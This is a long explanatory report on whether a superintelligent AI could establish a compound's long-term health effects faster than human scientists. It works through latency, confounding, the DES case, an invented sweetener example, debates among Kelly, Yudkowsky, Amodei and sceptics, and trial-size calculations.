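# Could a superintelligent AI find out a compound's long-term health effects faster than human scientists?

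## Why long-term health effects take so long to establish

A long-term health effect of a compound is a change in people's health, for better or worse, that appears only years after they are first exposed to it. The compound may be a drug, a food additive or a pollutant. Researchers who want to establish such an effect face two largely unrelated difficulties.

One reason is latency, the time between exposure and the appearance of its effect. For cancer, latency is sometimes 20 to 30 years or more, according to ICCVAM's *Rodent Bioassay Evaluation* (2008), a draft from a US government committee on safety testing. Researchers have no extra cases to count until that time has passed.

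The other difficulty is confounding, in which some third factor affects both who is exposed and who falls ill, and so can imitate or hide an effect. For example, people with diabetes have good reason to choose an artificial sweetener over sugar, and diabetes damages the kidneys. Anyone who simply compares sweetener users with everyone else will therefore tend to find more kidney disease among the users, even if the sweetener is harmless.

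Confounding and latency are separate problems. Longer follow-up doesn't correct for confounding, so comparing the wrong groups for forty years gives a very precise wrong answer. Even a perfectly fair comparison will miss effects that appear after it ends. An AI far more capable than any human scientist might therefore help a great deal with one of these problems and not much with the other.

### How researchers study these effects now

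Testing usually starts with cells and animals. The US National Toxicology Program (NTP) exposes rats and mice to a substance for 14 days, 13 weeks or two years, according to NTP's *Toxicology/Carcinogenicity*. Two years is most of a rat's life, so even slow effects have a chance to appear, but effects in rats may not match those in people. The NTP treats tumours in the animals as a sign of potential hazard to people, and warns that a negative result does not prove a chemical safe, because each experiment covers only a limited set of conditions.

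For a drug, trials in people come next. The most trusted kind is the randomised trial, a study in which chance decides who receives the compound and who does not. A coin toss has no connection with anyone's diabetes, income or smoking, so the two groups start out alike on average, even in respects that nobody has thought to measure. Researchers then compare the groups on an endpoint, the outcome that the study counts, such as death, a fracture or kidney failure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes four phases of trial, with these sizes and lengths in FDA's *Step 3*, its guide to clinical research:

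| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | several months | what dose people tolerate, immediate side effects |
| 2 | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | side effects, early evidence on benefit |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | whether the drug works; most of the safety data |
| 4 | several thousand | no set length | safety monitoring after approval |

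Trials to show that an osteoporosis drug prevents fractures are much bigger. Companies typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because fractures are infrequent even in people at high risk. These figures come from *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), an essay by Teslo, a researcher who works on speeding up trials.

The median time in clinical development for an innovative drug is 8.3 years, and the whole path from research to approval takes 12 to 15 years, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026). But little of that time is spent observing people who take the drug. For a long-term drug against a condition that is not life-threatening, FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) gives the usual expectation as about 1,500 people treated in total, including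 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. The European Medicines Agency still lists the same international standard, *ICH E1 Population exposure*, as in effect.

The standard requires 100 people because, if a drug caused a serious harm in 3% of people within a year, the chance that all 100 would escape it is about 5% (0.97 to the power of 100). A year without that harm in 100 people therefore gives reasonable assurance that the true rate is no higher than 3%, but no assurance about year fifteen. Regulators knew this when they wrote the standard, but reasoned that most side effects first appear within a few months. They asked for larger or longer studies where animal results or experience with a related drug suggested a late effect, so the standard misses late effects that no one suspects.

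Safety assessments of food additives rely more heavily on animal studies. The FDA typically sets an acceptable daily intake by taking a dose that caused no harm in animals and multiplying it by a safety factor, often 1/100. For additives of the highest concern, it recommends animal studies lasting a year or longer.

After a product reaches the market, regulators collect reports of suspected side effects, and epidemiologists can begin cohort studies, which follow a group of people over time and record their exposures and illnesses. A cohort study can run for decades and include hundreds of thousands of people. But it is usually observational, meaning that the participants, their doctors or their circumstances determined who was exposed. Exposed and unexposed people may therefore differ in other ways that affect their health, known as confounders. Most long studies have this problem, because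 randomised studies, which assign exposure by chance, are mostly short.

### The case of diethylstilbestrol

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors prescribed to pregnant women from 1940 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage and premature labour. A randomised trial that William Dieckmann of the University of Chicago published in 1953 showed that it had no benefit (UChicago Medicine, *The DES saga*, 2018). Prescriptions fell after this and other studies but did not stop.

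In the late 1960s Arthur Herbst, a gynaecologist in Boston, began to see young women with clear cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina. This rare cancer typically develops in elderly women, according to NTP's *Report on Carcinogens, Fourteenth Edition*. Herbst's hospital had no record before 1966 of any vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. To look for a cause, Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer matched each of eight patients with four healthy women born in the same hospital within five days of her (*Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, 1971). They asked all the women's mothers about their pregnancies, including drugs, smoking, X-rays, bleeding and earlier miscarriages. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES.

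Confounding was an obvious concern because doctors gave DES to women who were bleeding or had miscarried before. The troubled pregnancies, rather than the drug, might have caused the tumours. Herbst and his colleagues found that bleeding and earlier miscarriage were associated with the cancer, but less strongly than DES was, as one would expect if the drug was the cause and these problems were the reason for prescribing it. Later research supported this explanation. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*, women exposed in the womb have about 40 times the usual risk of this cancer, and roughly 1 in 1,000 of them developed it.

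Dieckmann's trial assigned women to the drug at random, so confounding was not the problem. But its endpoints concerned the pregnancy, and the daughters were toddlers at most when the results came out. Even following the daughters for life might have missed the cancer. A group of 1,000 treated mothers would have had around 500 daughters, and at a rate of 1 case in 1,000, more likely than not none of them would have developed it.

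The follow-up is still going on. In *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, White, Weir and colleagues (2022) counted cases in American cancer registries among women born from 1947 to 1971, when DES was in use. They found 112 cases at ages 60 to 64, compared with the 62 expected from the rates of earlier generations. The margin of error ranges from almost no excess to more than a threefold excess, and the researchers knew only when the women were born, not whose mothers had taken the drug. More than eighty years after DES was first prescribed, nobody could say with confidence whether the added risk ever ends.

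Herbst was able to spot the effect because a handful of teenagers had a cancer normally seen in old women. If DES had instead raised the risk of a common disease of middle age by a fifth, no doctor would have noticed anything unusual.

### A worked example: the sweetener

Less obvious harms are harder to establish. Suppose a new sweetener raises the 20-year risk of chronic kidney disease, a lasting loss of kidney function, from 5% to 6%. If 10,000 people all used it, 600 of them would develop the disease within 20 years, compared with 500 if they all avoided it. Suppose also that none of the extra 100 cases appears in the first ten years, and that people who choose the sweetener are already at higher risk on average because more of them are overweight or diabetic.

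The compound and the numbers are invented, but the numbers are plausible. An increase from 5% to 6% multiplies the risk by only 1.2, but among ten million users it means 100,000 additional patients. A three-year randomised trial of this sweetener would find no effect, however many volunteers it had. A 20-year cohort study would find more kidney disease among users, but it would overestimate the sweetener's effect because it would also count cases caused by diabetes and weight.

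Real sweeteners have produced similarly conflicting evidence. In the randomised trials reviewed for the World Health Organization's *Use of non-sugar sweeteners* (2023), most of which lasted three months or less, people who used sweeteners ended up slightly lighter. In cohort studies, heavier use was associated with obesity and, over an average of 13 years, with more diabetes, heart disease and death. The trials may have been too short to detect the harm. The cohort results may also reflect reverse causation, in which people already developing an illness take up the product because of it, as when someone gains weight, worries about diabetes and switches to diet drinks. The WHO could not rule this out, and partly for that reason it made its advice against using sweeteners for weight control only conditional.

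Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Association of artificial sweeteners intake and risk of CKD*, followed 156,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British health database, for a median of 13.3 years. Those who added four or more teaspoons or tablets of sweetener a day to their drinks and cereal developed chronic kidney disease at 1.78 times the rate of people who added none. But 12.4% of these heavy users had a history of diabetes at the start, against 5.2% of non-users, and obesity and hypertension were also more common among them. Adjusting for age, sex and race lowered the ratio to 1.52. Also adjusting for weight, initial kidney function, smoking, education and similar factors lowered it to 1.24, and adding diet and existing illnesses lowered it to 1.19. A separate analysis that paired heavy users with similar non-users gave a ratio of 1.09.

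So about three quarters of the apparent harm disappeared as the researchers took account of more differences between the groups. The remaining figure, 1.19, is almost exactly the effect in the invented example. It could be a real effect of sweeteners, or it could just as easily come from other differences between the groups that the researchers did not measure, or measured badly. Wang and colleagues conclude that sweeteners increased the risk of kidney disease, but a study of this design cannot establish that.

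### What the question supposes, and three ways to read it

No superintelligent AI exists yet. This report uses the term for an AI that is far better than the best human experts at every kind of reasoning, can run many fast copies of itself and can direct experiments. It could read every paper and medical record people give it access to, order laboratory work and organise trials with volunteers. Directing laboratory experiments is the least speculative of these abilities. OpenAI describes laboratories where AI and robots already run the whole cycle of designing, making and testing, and have cut it from months to days.

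The system cannot break physical law. It cannot recover a blood sample that nobody took, or make a volunteer's kidneys age twenty years in less than twenty years. These assumptions are deliberately generous, because if even this system would have to wait for an answer, the delay is not due to a lack of intelligence.

In the most ambitious sense of "finding out faster", the system would get the answer with no new data. On the day the sweetener went on sale, it would use the chemical structure, the animal results and everything medicine has ever recorded to work out that the 20-year risk will be 6% rather than 5%. This would be less remarkable for a compound that people have already been eating for thirty years, since the evidence may be in records that nobody has analysed properly.

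On a more modest reading, the question is only whether the system could get the answer sooner or with less new data, such as with five years of study instead of twenty, or with far fewer volunteers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was talking about this when he speculated that clinical trials might come to take one year. Teslo objected in response that bodies need time to develop side effects.

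Others also have to accept the answer. Even if the system were right about the sweetener and could explain why, a regulator might decline to ban a popular product based only on an argument. Correct findings about DES were not always accepted quickly. UChicago Medicine notes that the National Academy of Sciences still rated the drug "possibly effective" ten years after Dieckmann's trial had found it useless against miscarriage. In 1971, however, a study of eight patients led the FDA to warn doctors within months not to give it to pregnant women.

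## Whether thinking can take the place of experiments

The dispute over whether a superintelligent system would have to wait for experiments is older than today's AI. In *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that it would. He was answering people who expected a machine smarter than humans to solve every technical problem, including death, soon after its arrival. One of them, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, was taking 250 pills a day in the hope of living until then. Kelly agreed that such a machine might well exist by 2045, but he thought little would change immediately after it arrived.

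### Kelly's argument and a reply

Kelly argued that people lack the data to work out how a cell ages, so nobody could do it just by reading the scientific literature, however clever they were. The missing data, in Kelly's view, have to come from experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism. A computer model of a cell could run much faster than a real one, but Kelly pointed out that researchers would still have to check the model against real cells, at their slower speed.

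If the premises are true, intelligence alone cannot produce instant cures, but we can't tell from them how long the delay would be. Kelly himself hoped that AI would speed up discovery significantly, and an experiment on living things can take an afternoon or forty years.

*Think Twice*, a 2013 blog post written in reply, disputes the first and third premises. It gives examples of inventions that came long after people had everything they needed to make them. The Greeks and Romans could have built a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Perhaps some medical answers could likewise be found from what is already known. The post also describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, which holds only about 168 bits of information.

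The participants could do this because they had seen Napoleon's face many times. Someone who had never seen a picture of him could not have done it with 42 pixels. So people can learn a lot from a little new data if they already have plenty of old data about the same thing, and a superintelligent system would find it much easier to work out the sweetener's effects if people had been eating a close chemical relative for decades. The balloon is a less useful precedent, since anyone who thinks of building one can find out the same day whether it flies.

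The author disputes the third premise, arguing that a superintelligence could run experiments faster and in parallel, use less material and choose better experiments. One existing machine tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. This argument is a good answer to Kelly for chemistry and for many questions about cells.

Faster thinking is a poor substitute for experiments when a disease takes decades to appear. The author imagines a mind that runs ten million times faster than a human one, and suggests that human calendar time would mean little to it. But if that mind gave volunteers the sweetener, the first extra case of kidney disease would still be more than ten years away, a wait that would feel to the mind like a hundred million years. It could plan the study superbly, but it would not get the result any sooner.

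### How much a superintelligence could learn from very little data

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made a much bolder claim in *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, a civilisation of unusually clever humans receives a message from another universe through flickering stars, at one bit per second. After six weeks they have about four million bits, which encode a picture. A second picture arrives ten years later and a third ten years after that. By then they have worked out much of the other universe's physics.

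Yudkowsky argued that humans extract only a tiny fraction of the information in what they see. He wrote that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

Yudkowsky accepted that his ideal reasoner has limits. It is Bayesian, meaning that it gives every hypothesis a probability and revises these probabilities according to how well each hypothesis predicted the data. One bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and it carries no information about a quantity with which it is entirely uncorrelated. Yudkowsky mentioned the second limit only in passing, but it is the important one for the sweetener.

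Suppose a randomised trial of the sweetener has run for ten years. The system wants to compare two hypotheses: that the sweetener is harmless, and that it causes extra kidney disease, but only after the tenth year. Bayes' rule gives the odds of harm:

odds after the trial = odds before the trial × P(data if harmful) / P(data if harmless)

If the data are the numbers of people who developed kidney disease, both hypotheses predict exactly the same thing, so the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. A larger trial or a more intelligent system would not alter this.

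The system could get around this by measuring something other than cases. In the example, no extra cases appear for ten years, but the kidneys may be changing before then. If the sweetener slowly scars them from the first year, a blood test or tissue sample might show a difference, and a superintelligence might learn a lot from a very faint signal. This approach works only if something measurable changes.

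titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, made a similar objection about the apple. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on them roughly ten billion times harder. Filming more apples would not solve the problem, because the wind is not purely random. Two apples side by side alter the flow of air between them, which may push them very slightly together, and nobody could tell this apart from gravity in the videos. This is a form of confounding.

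Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between two balls, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal concludes that scientists have to isolate the thing they want to measure and build instruments suited to it, and that no amount of intelligence makes up for observations that lack the necessary information.

titotal was attacking a strong reading of the webcam passage, in which the system works out that the theory is probably true. In the comments on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, the forum version of the post, one reader defended Yudkowsky by estimating that the laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte, while an image holds megabytes. Another replied that the laws are the short part. The system would also have to work out that there is a camera, a planet and an apple, and how the laws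 produce these particular pixels. All of that takes far longer to describe.

Even if thinking could only supply the right hypothesis, that would be useful. A competent toxicologist could already suggest dozens of ways a new sweetener might cause harm after many years, such as kidney damage. A superintelligent system might be much better at ranking them by likelihood. Since drug regulators ask for longer studies mainly when they have a reason to suspect a late effect, a good ranking could get the right study started years earlier, though someone would still have to carry it out.

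### Does the example of Einstein carry over to medicine?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to general relativity in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Einstein completed the theory in 1915. Its famous test came in 1919, when astronomers photographed stars during a solar eclipse and found that the Sun bent their light as he had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares put the wait at eight years, but it was under four. They argue that it did not hold up science, because careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was right. It explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

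Old observations can confirm a new theory, as observations of Mercury's orbit did for Einstein's theory of gravity, but the circumstances in that case were unusually favourable. Astronomers had tracked Mercury for a very long time, and after they allowed for the pull of the other planets, a clear discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century remained. Einstein's theory gave the right figure without any adjustable numbers. The same law also applies to every planet.

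No observations exist of people who have eaten a new sweetener for twenty years. A model of how the body absorbs it and how the kidneys respond over decades would have many adjustable numbers, many of which would differ from person to person. A modeller could probably get a risk of 5%, 6% or 9% by choosing different reasonable-looking values. The basic chemistry may be well understood, but most of the difficulty lies in using it to predict what will happen to a patient.

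The comparison works better for a compound people have used for decades, because medical records may contain data equivalent to the Mercury observations, though much messier.

Biology had an impressive success of this kind in 2021, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the three-dimensional shapes of all the proteins in the human body. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026) explains that this was possible because laboratory scientists had spent decades building a large, standardised collection of protein structures and already had ways to check the predictions. The people Kelly criticised in 2008 had imagined a superintelligence solving protein folding in a few hours. AlphaFold, a far less capable system, did much of the job, but it relied on those decades of experiments. No comparable collection exists for the 20-year effects of compounds on people.

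### Six ways to need fewer or faster experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that experiments would slow a superintelligence down. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the trip to 1.2 hours (2/10 + 1), but no car could cut it below one hour. They think research is less constrained than this, because a clever enough reasoner can also reduce the time spent on experiments, which corresponds to the hour in the shop. They suggest six ways to do so.

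The first is to **think harder about existing observations**. Nobody has eaten the new sweetener before, so the system would have to rely on similar compounds. If people have eaten those for decades, the silent period is no obstacle because it has already passed. How useful the observations are depends on how similar the compounds are to the sweetener. Data on a close relative might suggest that the kidneys are at risk, but would be weak evidence that the risk is 6% rather than 5%.

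Another option is to **find a faster test that is just as reliable**, such as a blood test in the first year that predicts kidney disease in the fifteenth. This could save more time than anything else on the list, but only if the sweetener causes an early change that the test can detect. Researchers also need evidence that the test predicts the disease, and for a new kind of damage, that evidence may take years to collect.

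The system could also **run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel**. This works if the tests go wrong in different ways, because their errors then average out. Suppose the compound adds 1 percentage point of risk, and 10,000 samples of kidney tissue each give an estimate of that added risk that is typically off by 10 points at random. Averaging them reduces the random error to 0.1 points. But if every estimate is also 3 points too low because none of the tissue has been exposed for twenty years, the average will be 3 points too low however many samples there are, which is enough to hide the added risk.

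Studying more people has the same problem. A study of 240,000 people for one month includes as many person-years as a study of 1,000 people for twenty years, but it has no data on what happens to people in the eleventh year.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest **combining many experiments into one** and having the AI untangle the results. For instance, 10,000 volunteers could test twenty additives, with a separate coin toss deciding whether each person receives each additive. Every volunteer would then count towards all twenty comparisons. The analysis could get complicated if the additives affected one another, but a superintelligence should be good at that. The trial would be very efficient, but it would still take as long as a trial of the sweetener alone.

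New devices could make experiments faster. One proposal is a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that an AI could direct its chemistry without waiting for human technicians. Devices like this could remove most of the delay in making and testing compounds in the laboratory, but a volunteer's kidneys would still age at the same rate. A very sensitive implanted kidney monitor might help more, but only if there is an early change to detect.

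The last suggestion is to skip the test and **design something that works whichever hypothesis is true**. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of early GPS satellites, which had one clock setting that allowed for Einstein's theory and one that did not. A food company might choose a different sweetener that passes through the gut without entering the blood, and so never reaches the kidneys. It could do this immediately, whether or not there is a silent period.

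This may well be the most useful of the six in practice, but it wouldn't show whether the original sweetener was harmful, and the replacement might have late effects of its own. It would also be little help to people who have already been exposed to a pollutant or who need a drug that has no good substitute.

For the sweetener, three of the six (faster tests, parallel tests and new devices) can give an earlier answer only if something measurable happens early. Combining experiments reduces the number of volunteers needed but doesn't shorten the wait. Old data could give an early answer if a closely enough related compound has a long record.

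Yudkowsky and Soares offer the Human Genome Project as evidence that clever people find ways around bottlenecks. It was due to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the mapping done in the last two years. But while two machines can read DNA twice as fast as one, adding machines doesn't shorten the wait for a disease that appears years after exposure.

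### Amodei's middle position

Dario Amodei of Anthropic takes a position between Kelly's and Yudkowsky's. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he rejects both the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little because data and social institutions limit the pace of progress.

Amodei borrows his framework from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He suggests asking in the same way how much more intelligence would help with a given task, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence", and what would run short once intelligence was plentiful. He thinks progress could be limited by the speed of the physical world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of complex systems, and people's unwillingness to change their rules and habits. The laws of physics set a further, absolute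 limit. He expects a superintelligence to find ways around many of the other limits over time, for example by inventing a cell test that replaces an animal experiment.

Amodei envisions AI as a "virtual biologist" that would design experiments, direct robots or human staff to run them, and invent new ways of measuring things. He thinks many biologists underestimate AI because they picture it as a tool for analysing data, and such a tool cannot make up for bad or missing data.

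Amodei estimates that major discoveries, often new techniques for measuring or altering living systems, come roughly once a year and drive more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people make many of these discoveries, which often come later than they could have. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that talent is the main shortage, and that AI could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold. That would give 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

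He is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and scientists have to repeat the cycle of experiment and redesign a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. An AI could run many cycles side by side, but each would still take time. If a cycle takes three months, a project can complete forty in a row in ten years. For the sweetener, one cycle takes more than ten years if the researchers have to wait for cases.

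So even if Amodei's forecast is right, the answer about the sweetener could take a long time. He mentions that studies of long-term outcomes can take decades. In a footnote, he admits that scientists might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years without yet knowing it. He also argues that trials go much faster when a treatment works very well, as with the Covid vaccines, which were approved in nine months. The sweetener is harder to test quickly because its effect is small and appears late.

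Amodei's forecast is an educated guess, as he says. He bases the tenfold figure on his reading of the history of biology and his own experience as a biologist, not on a calculation. He also runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in being optimistic about it.

Several commenters in a forum discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, thought Amodei was too cautious because he seemed to imagine AIs only a little smarter than the best humans. One asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way round these bottlenecks when AIs could put more intellectual effort into them than our whole civilisation has spent on any topic. This is a fair point about bottlenecks in general, since nobody can list all the methods a much better scientist might invent, but a new method would still need something to measure.

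### The sceptics

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases* (2025) that we can learn little about medicine from the success of language models. These models were trained on billions of real examples of language, and no comparable dataset describes human bodies in molecular detail. People can also see immediately whether a model has written a good paragraph, but a treatment's effects may take decades to emerge.

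One commenter replied that a superintelligence could run trillions of experiments on tiny laboratory chips and use animals that develop disease quickly, such as genetically modified zebrafish that get cancer within two to four weeks. Miller answered that this piled one assumption on another.

Miller's point about data is the weaker of the two. He guesses that we have perhaps 0.01% of the data needed to cure ageing, but he doesn't explain where the figure comes from, and a superintelligence could help collect more if enough people agreed to take part. The slow feedback is harder to fix. If a system predicts that a new sweetener will be safe over twenty years of use, nobody can fully check the prediction until those years have passed. Researchers could test the system on older compounds by giving it only the early data and comparing its predictions with what happened later. But this requires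 compounds whose long-term effects are already established, and these are scarce because of confounding.

Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that science will be limited by our ability to gather the most useful observations, as well as by cleverness. He gave the example of extending primате lifespans, which there is no practical way to measure in large numbers. Kimmel's company would benefit greatly from a shortcut, so he has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

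In a November 2026 interview, Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board, disagreed with Amodei's claim that AI could cure cancer within a decade. According to Zhao's *Novartis CEO Questions the AI Industry's Expectations of Curing Cancer* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, Narasimhan estimates that we understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body. He expects AI to cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to 8 over the next decade, and hopes it will raise the success rate of drugs entering human trials from 8% to 12%. He thinks researchers will still have to test compounds in animals and then in people.

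Narasimhan is forecasting what AI will do for the drug industry in the next ten years, which may be much less than a superintelligence could do. The 5% figure is a rough impression, since nobody has a complete list of what happens in the body. Still, poor understanding makes it much harder to predict a late effect from a compound's chemistry, though it is less of an obstacle to finding one by observation. Herbst and his colleagues linked DES to cancer without knowing how the drug caused it, but only after the daughters had grown up and some had fallen ill.

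## How much of a long study is waiting

The work in a long health study consists of designing it, getting approval, recruiting participants and analysing the results. Between recruitment and analysis, researchers follow the participants and wait to see who falls ill. A superintelligent system could speed up only the work, so the time it could save depends on how much of the study is work.

### Amdahl's law

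A rule from computing shows how to calculate the saving. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only those parts of a program that the processors can share. In general, if a fraction f of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a trial of the invented sweetener needs 2 years of preparation, 20 years of follow-up and 1 year of analysis. Preparation and analysis take 3 of the 23 years, so f is 3/23. Doing that work ten times faster would shorten the trial to 20.3 years. Doing it instantly would shorten the trial to 20 years, a speed-up of 23/20, or 1.15.

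That gain is small, even with an unlimited increase in speed, because the follow-up is long. If the same trial needed only one year of follow-up, doing the rest of the work instantly would cut it from four years to one. Assuming instant work is also generous, since ethics committees, hospitals and volunteers would still act at human speed.

### Where the time goes in developing a drug

A successful drug took about 10.5 years from the start of Phase 1 to approval in 2011–2020, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. Phase 1 took 2.3 years, Phase 2 took 3.6, Phase 3 took 3.3 and the regulatory process took 1.3. (The median of 8.3 years given earlier leaves out the regulatory process.) Times vary a lot by field. A single clinical study lasts 3.9 years on average in cancer but 1.1 years for diseases of the sense organs, according to *Pipeline progress and portfolio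 management of the top 30 pharma companies*.

These totals include a lot of work. In China in 2023, only 56.3% of new drug trials began recruiting within six months, according to *Current landscape of innovative drug development and regulatory support in China*. But none of these figures separates recruitment from follow-up, so it helps to look at a single drug.

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills people within two to four years of diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine (2026) used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. The company says this early stage usually takes 2.5 to 4 years, but that its own average is 12 to 18 months.

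After that, rentosertib went through ordinary trials. In Phase 2a, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, those on 60 mg once a day could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The trial took 16 months, from the first patients joining in April 2023 to the last follow-up visit in August 2024. It needed only 12 weeks from each patient, so most of that time must have been spent finding patients.

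In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose in the Phase 3 trial, which will enrol 320 patients and last 52 weeks for each of them. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported that the company saved some time in China by going straight from Phase 2a to Phase 3. The time was saved by skipping a stage of testing (Phase 2b), not by following any patient for less time.

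The two rentosertib trials require a total of 64 weeks of treatment, or about 15 months. They will take well over four years from first patient to last, because even the first Phase 3 patient won't finish until September 2027. Most of that time is spent on work rather than waiting for the treatment to run its course, so if a superintelligent system could do all the work instantly, it could run both trials more than three times as fast. But the trials will only show what rentosertib does in the first year of use.

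So far AI has mostly sped up the stage before trials. Shortening discovery from 3.25 years to 1.25 (the midpoints of Insilico's ranges) and leaving the next 10.5 years unchanged speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.17. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports on a review in a leading drug-discovery journal that called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". The review found that AI had become good at identifying candidate drugs, but that these ran into the same difficulty as other drugs in Phase 2, where researchers have to show that a drug works in patients.

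### Waiting because cases are rare

Researchers may have to wait because the disease is rare and cases build up slowly, or because the compound takes years to cause harm. Enrolling more participants can make up for the rarity of cases, but it doesn't shorten the time the compound takes to cause harm.

The precision of a trial depends mainly on how many people in it develop the disease, not on how many take part. Statisticians call each case an event, and they commonly use a formula that Schoenfeld published in 1981 to work out how many events a trial needs:

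events = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the rate at which users of the compound develop the disease divided by the rate among non-users. A ratio of 1 means the rates are the same, and 1.2 means users develop the disease at a 20% higher rate. The formula uses the ratio's natural logarithm, ln HR, so that doubling the rate and halving it count as equally large effects.

The 1.96 means that if the compound does nothing, only 5% of trials will appear to show an effect. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting a real effect of the expected size. The 4 applies when the two groups are equally large.

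The formula's numerator is 31.36. For a hazard ratio of 1.2, (ln HR)² is 0.0332, so the trial needs about 943 events. For a hazard ratio of 3, (ln HR)² is 1.207, so 26 events are enough. The smaller effect, which is easy to miss, therefore requires about 36 times as many events.

Real studies show the same pattern. *Phase angle as a prognostic nutritional marker for survival in nasopharyngeal carcinoma*, a study of patients with a cancer of the upper throat, gives 37 as the number of deaths needed to detect the expected hazard ratio of 2.5. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* describes a heart-failure trial planned around a hazard ratio of about 0.85, meaning that treatment lowers the rate of death or hospitalisation by about 15%. The trial needed 1,156 events, or 1,548 for a 90% chance of success. About 54% of the patients would have an event during the trial, so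 1,156 events would take roughly 2,140 patients.

If a disease is rare, researchers can get the cases they need by following a few people for many years or many people for a few years. A superintelligent system could help with the second approach by finding and enrolling more volunteers than anyone can today.

### Waiting because the harm comes late

For the sweetener, the researchers want to distinguish a 20-year risk of 5% from one of 6%. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of people needed in each group:

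7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.01² ≈ 8,150

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)² again. Two groups of this size would have about 900 cases between them, close to the 943 from Schoenfeld's formula. (An increase from 5% to 6% corresponds to a hazard ratio slightly above 1.2.)

The table below applies this formula to shorter trials, assuming that ordinary cases appear at a steady 0.25% of participants a year, the extra cases also appear steadily once they begin, and nobody drops out. The second column is for a different sweetener that causes the same total harm over 20 years but starts causing it immediately.

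| Follow-up | People per group if harm starts at once | If harm starts after year 10 | If harm starts after year 10 and researchers count only later cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 172,000 | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| 5 years | 34,000 | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| 10 years | 16,800 | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| 12 years | 13,900 | 118,000 | 23,400 |
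| 15 years | 11,000 | 24,100 | 9,300 |
| 20 years | 8,150 | 8,150 | 4,600 |

If the harm started at once, a trial with 344,000 people could detect it within a year. A trial that size would be enormous but possible. For the original sweetener, even a trial of everyone on Earth would find no extra kidney disease in the first ten years.

After year 10, extra participants become useful again, and so does a good guess about the latency. Cases from the first decade are equally common in both groups on average, so they add noise but no information about the harm. Researchers who expected the harm to begin in year 11 could leave those cases out, and would then need 23,400 people per group after 12 years instead of 118,000. They would have to choose the starting year before seeing the results, since anyone who tries enough starting years afterwards will find one that makes the compound seem harmful.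 If they guessed wrong and the harm began in year 5, they would be discarding useful cases.

A superintelligent system that guessed the latency correctly, recruited 46,800 people and did all the work instantly could therefore have an answer after 12 years instead of 23. That would be about 1.9 times as fast, compared with 1.15 times from faster work alone. An answer within ten years would still require an early marker of kidney damage.

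### Could a better analysis manage with fewer cases?

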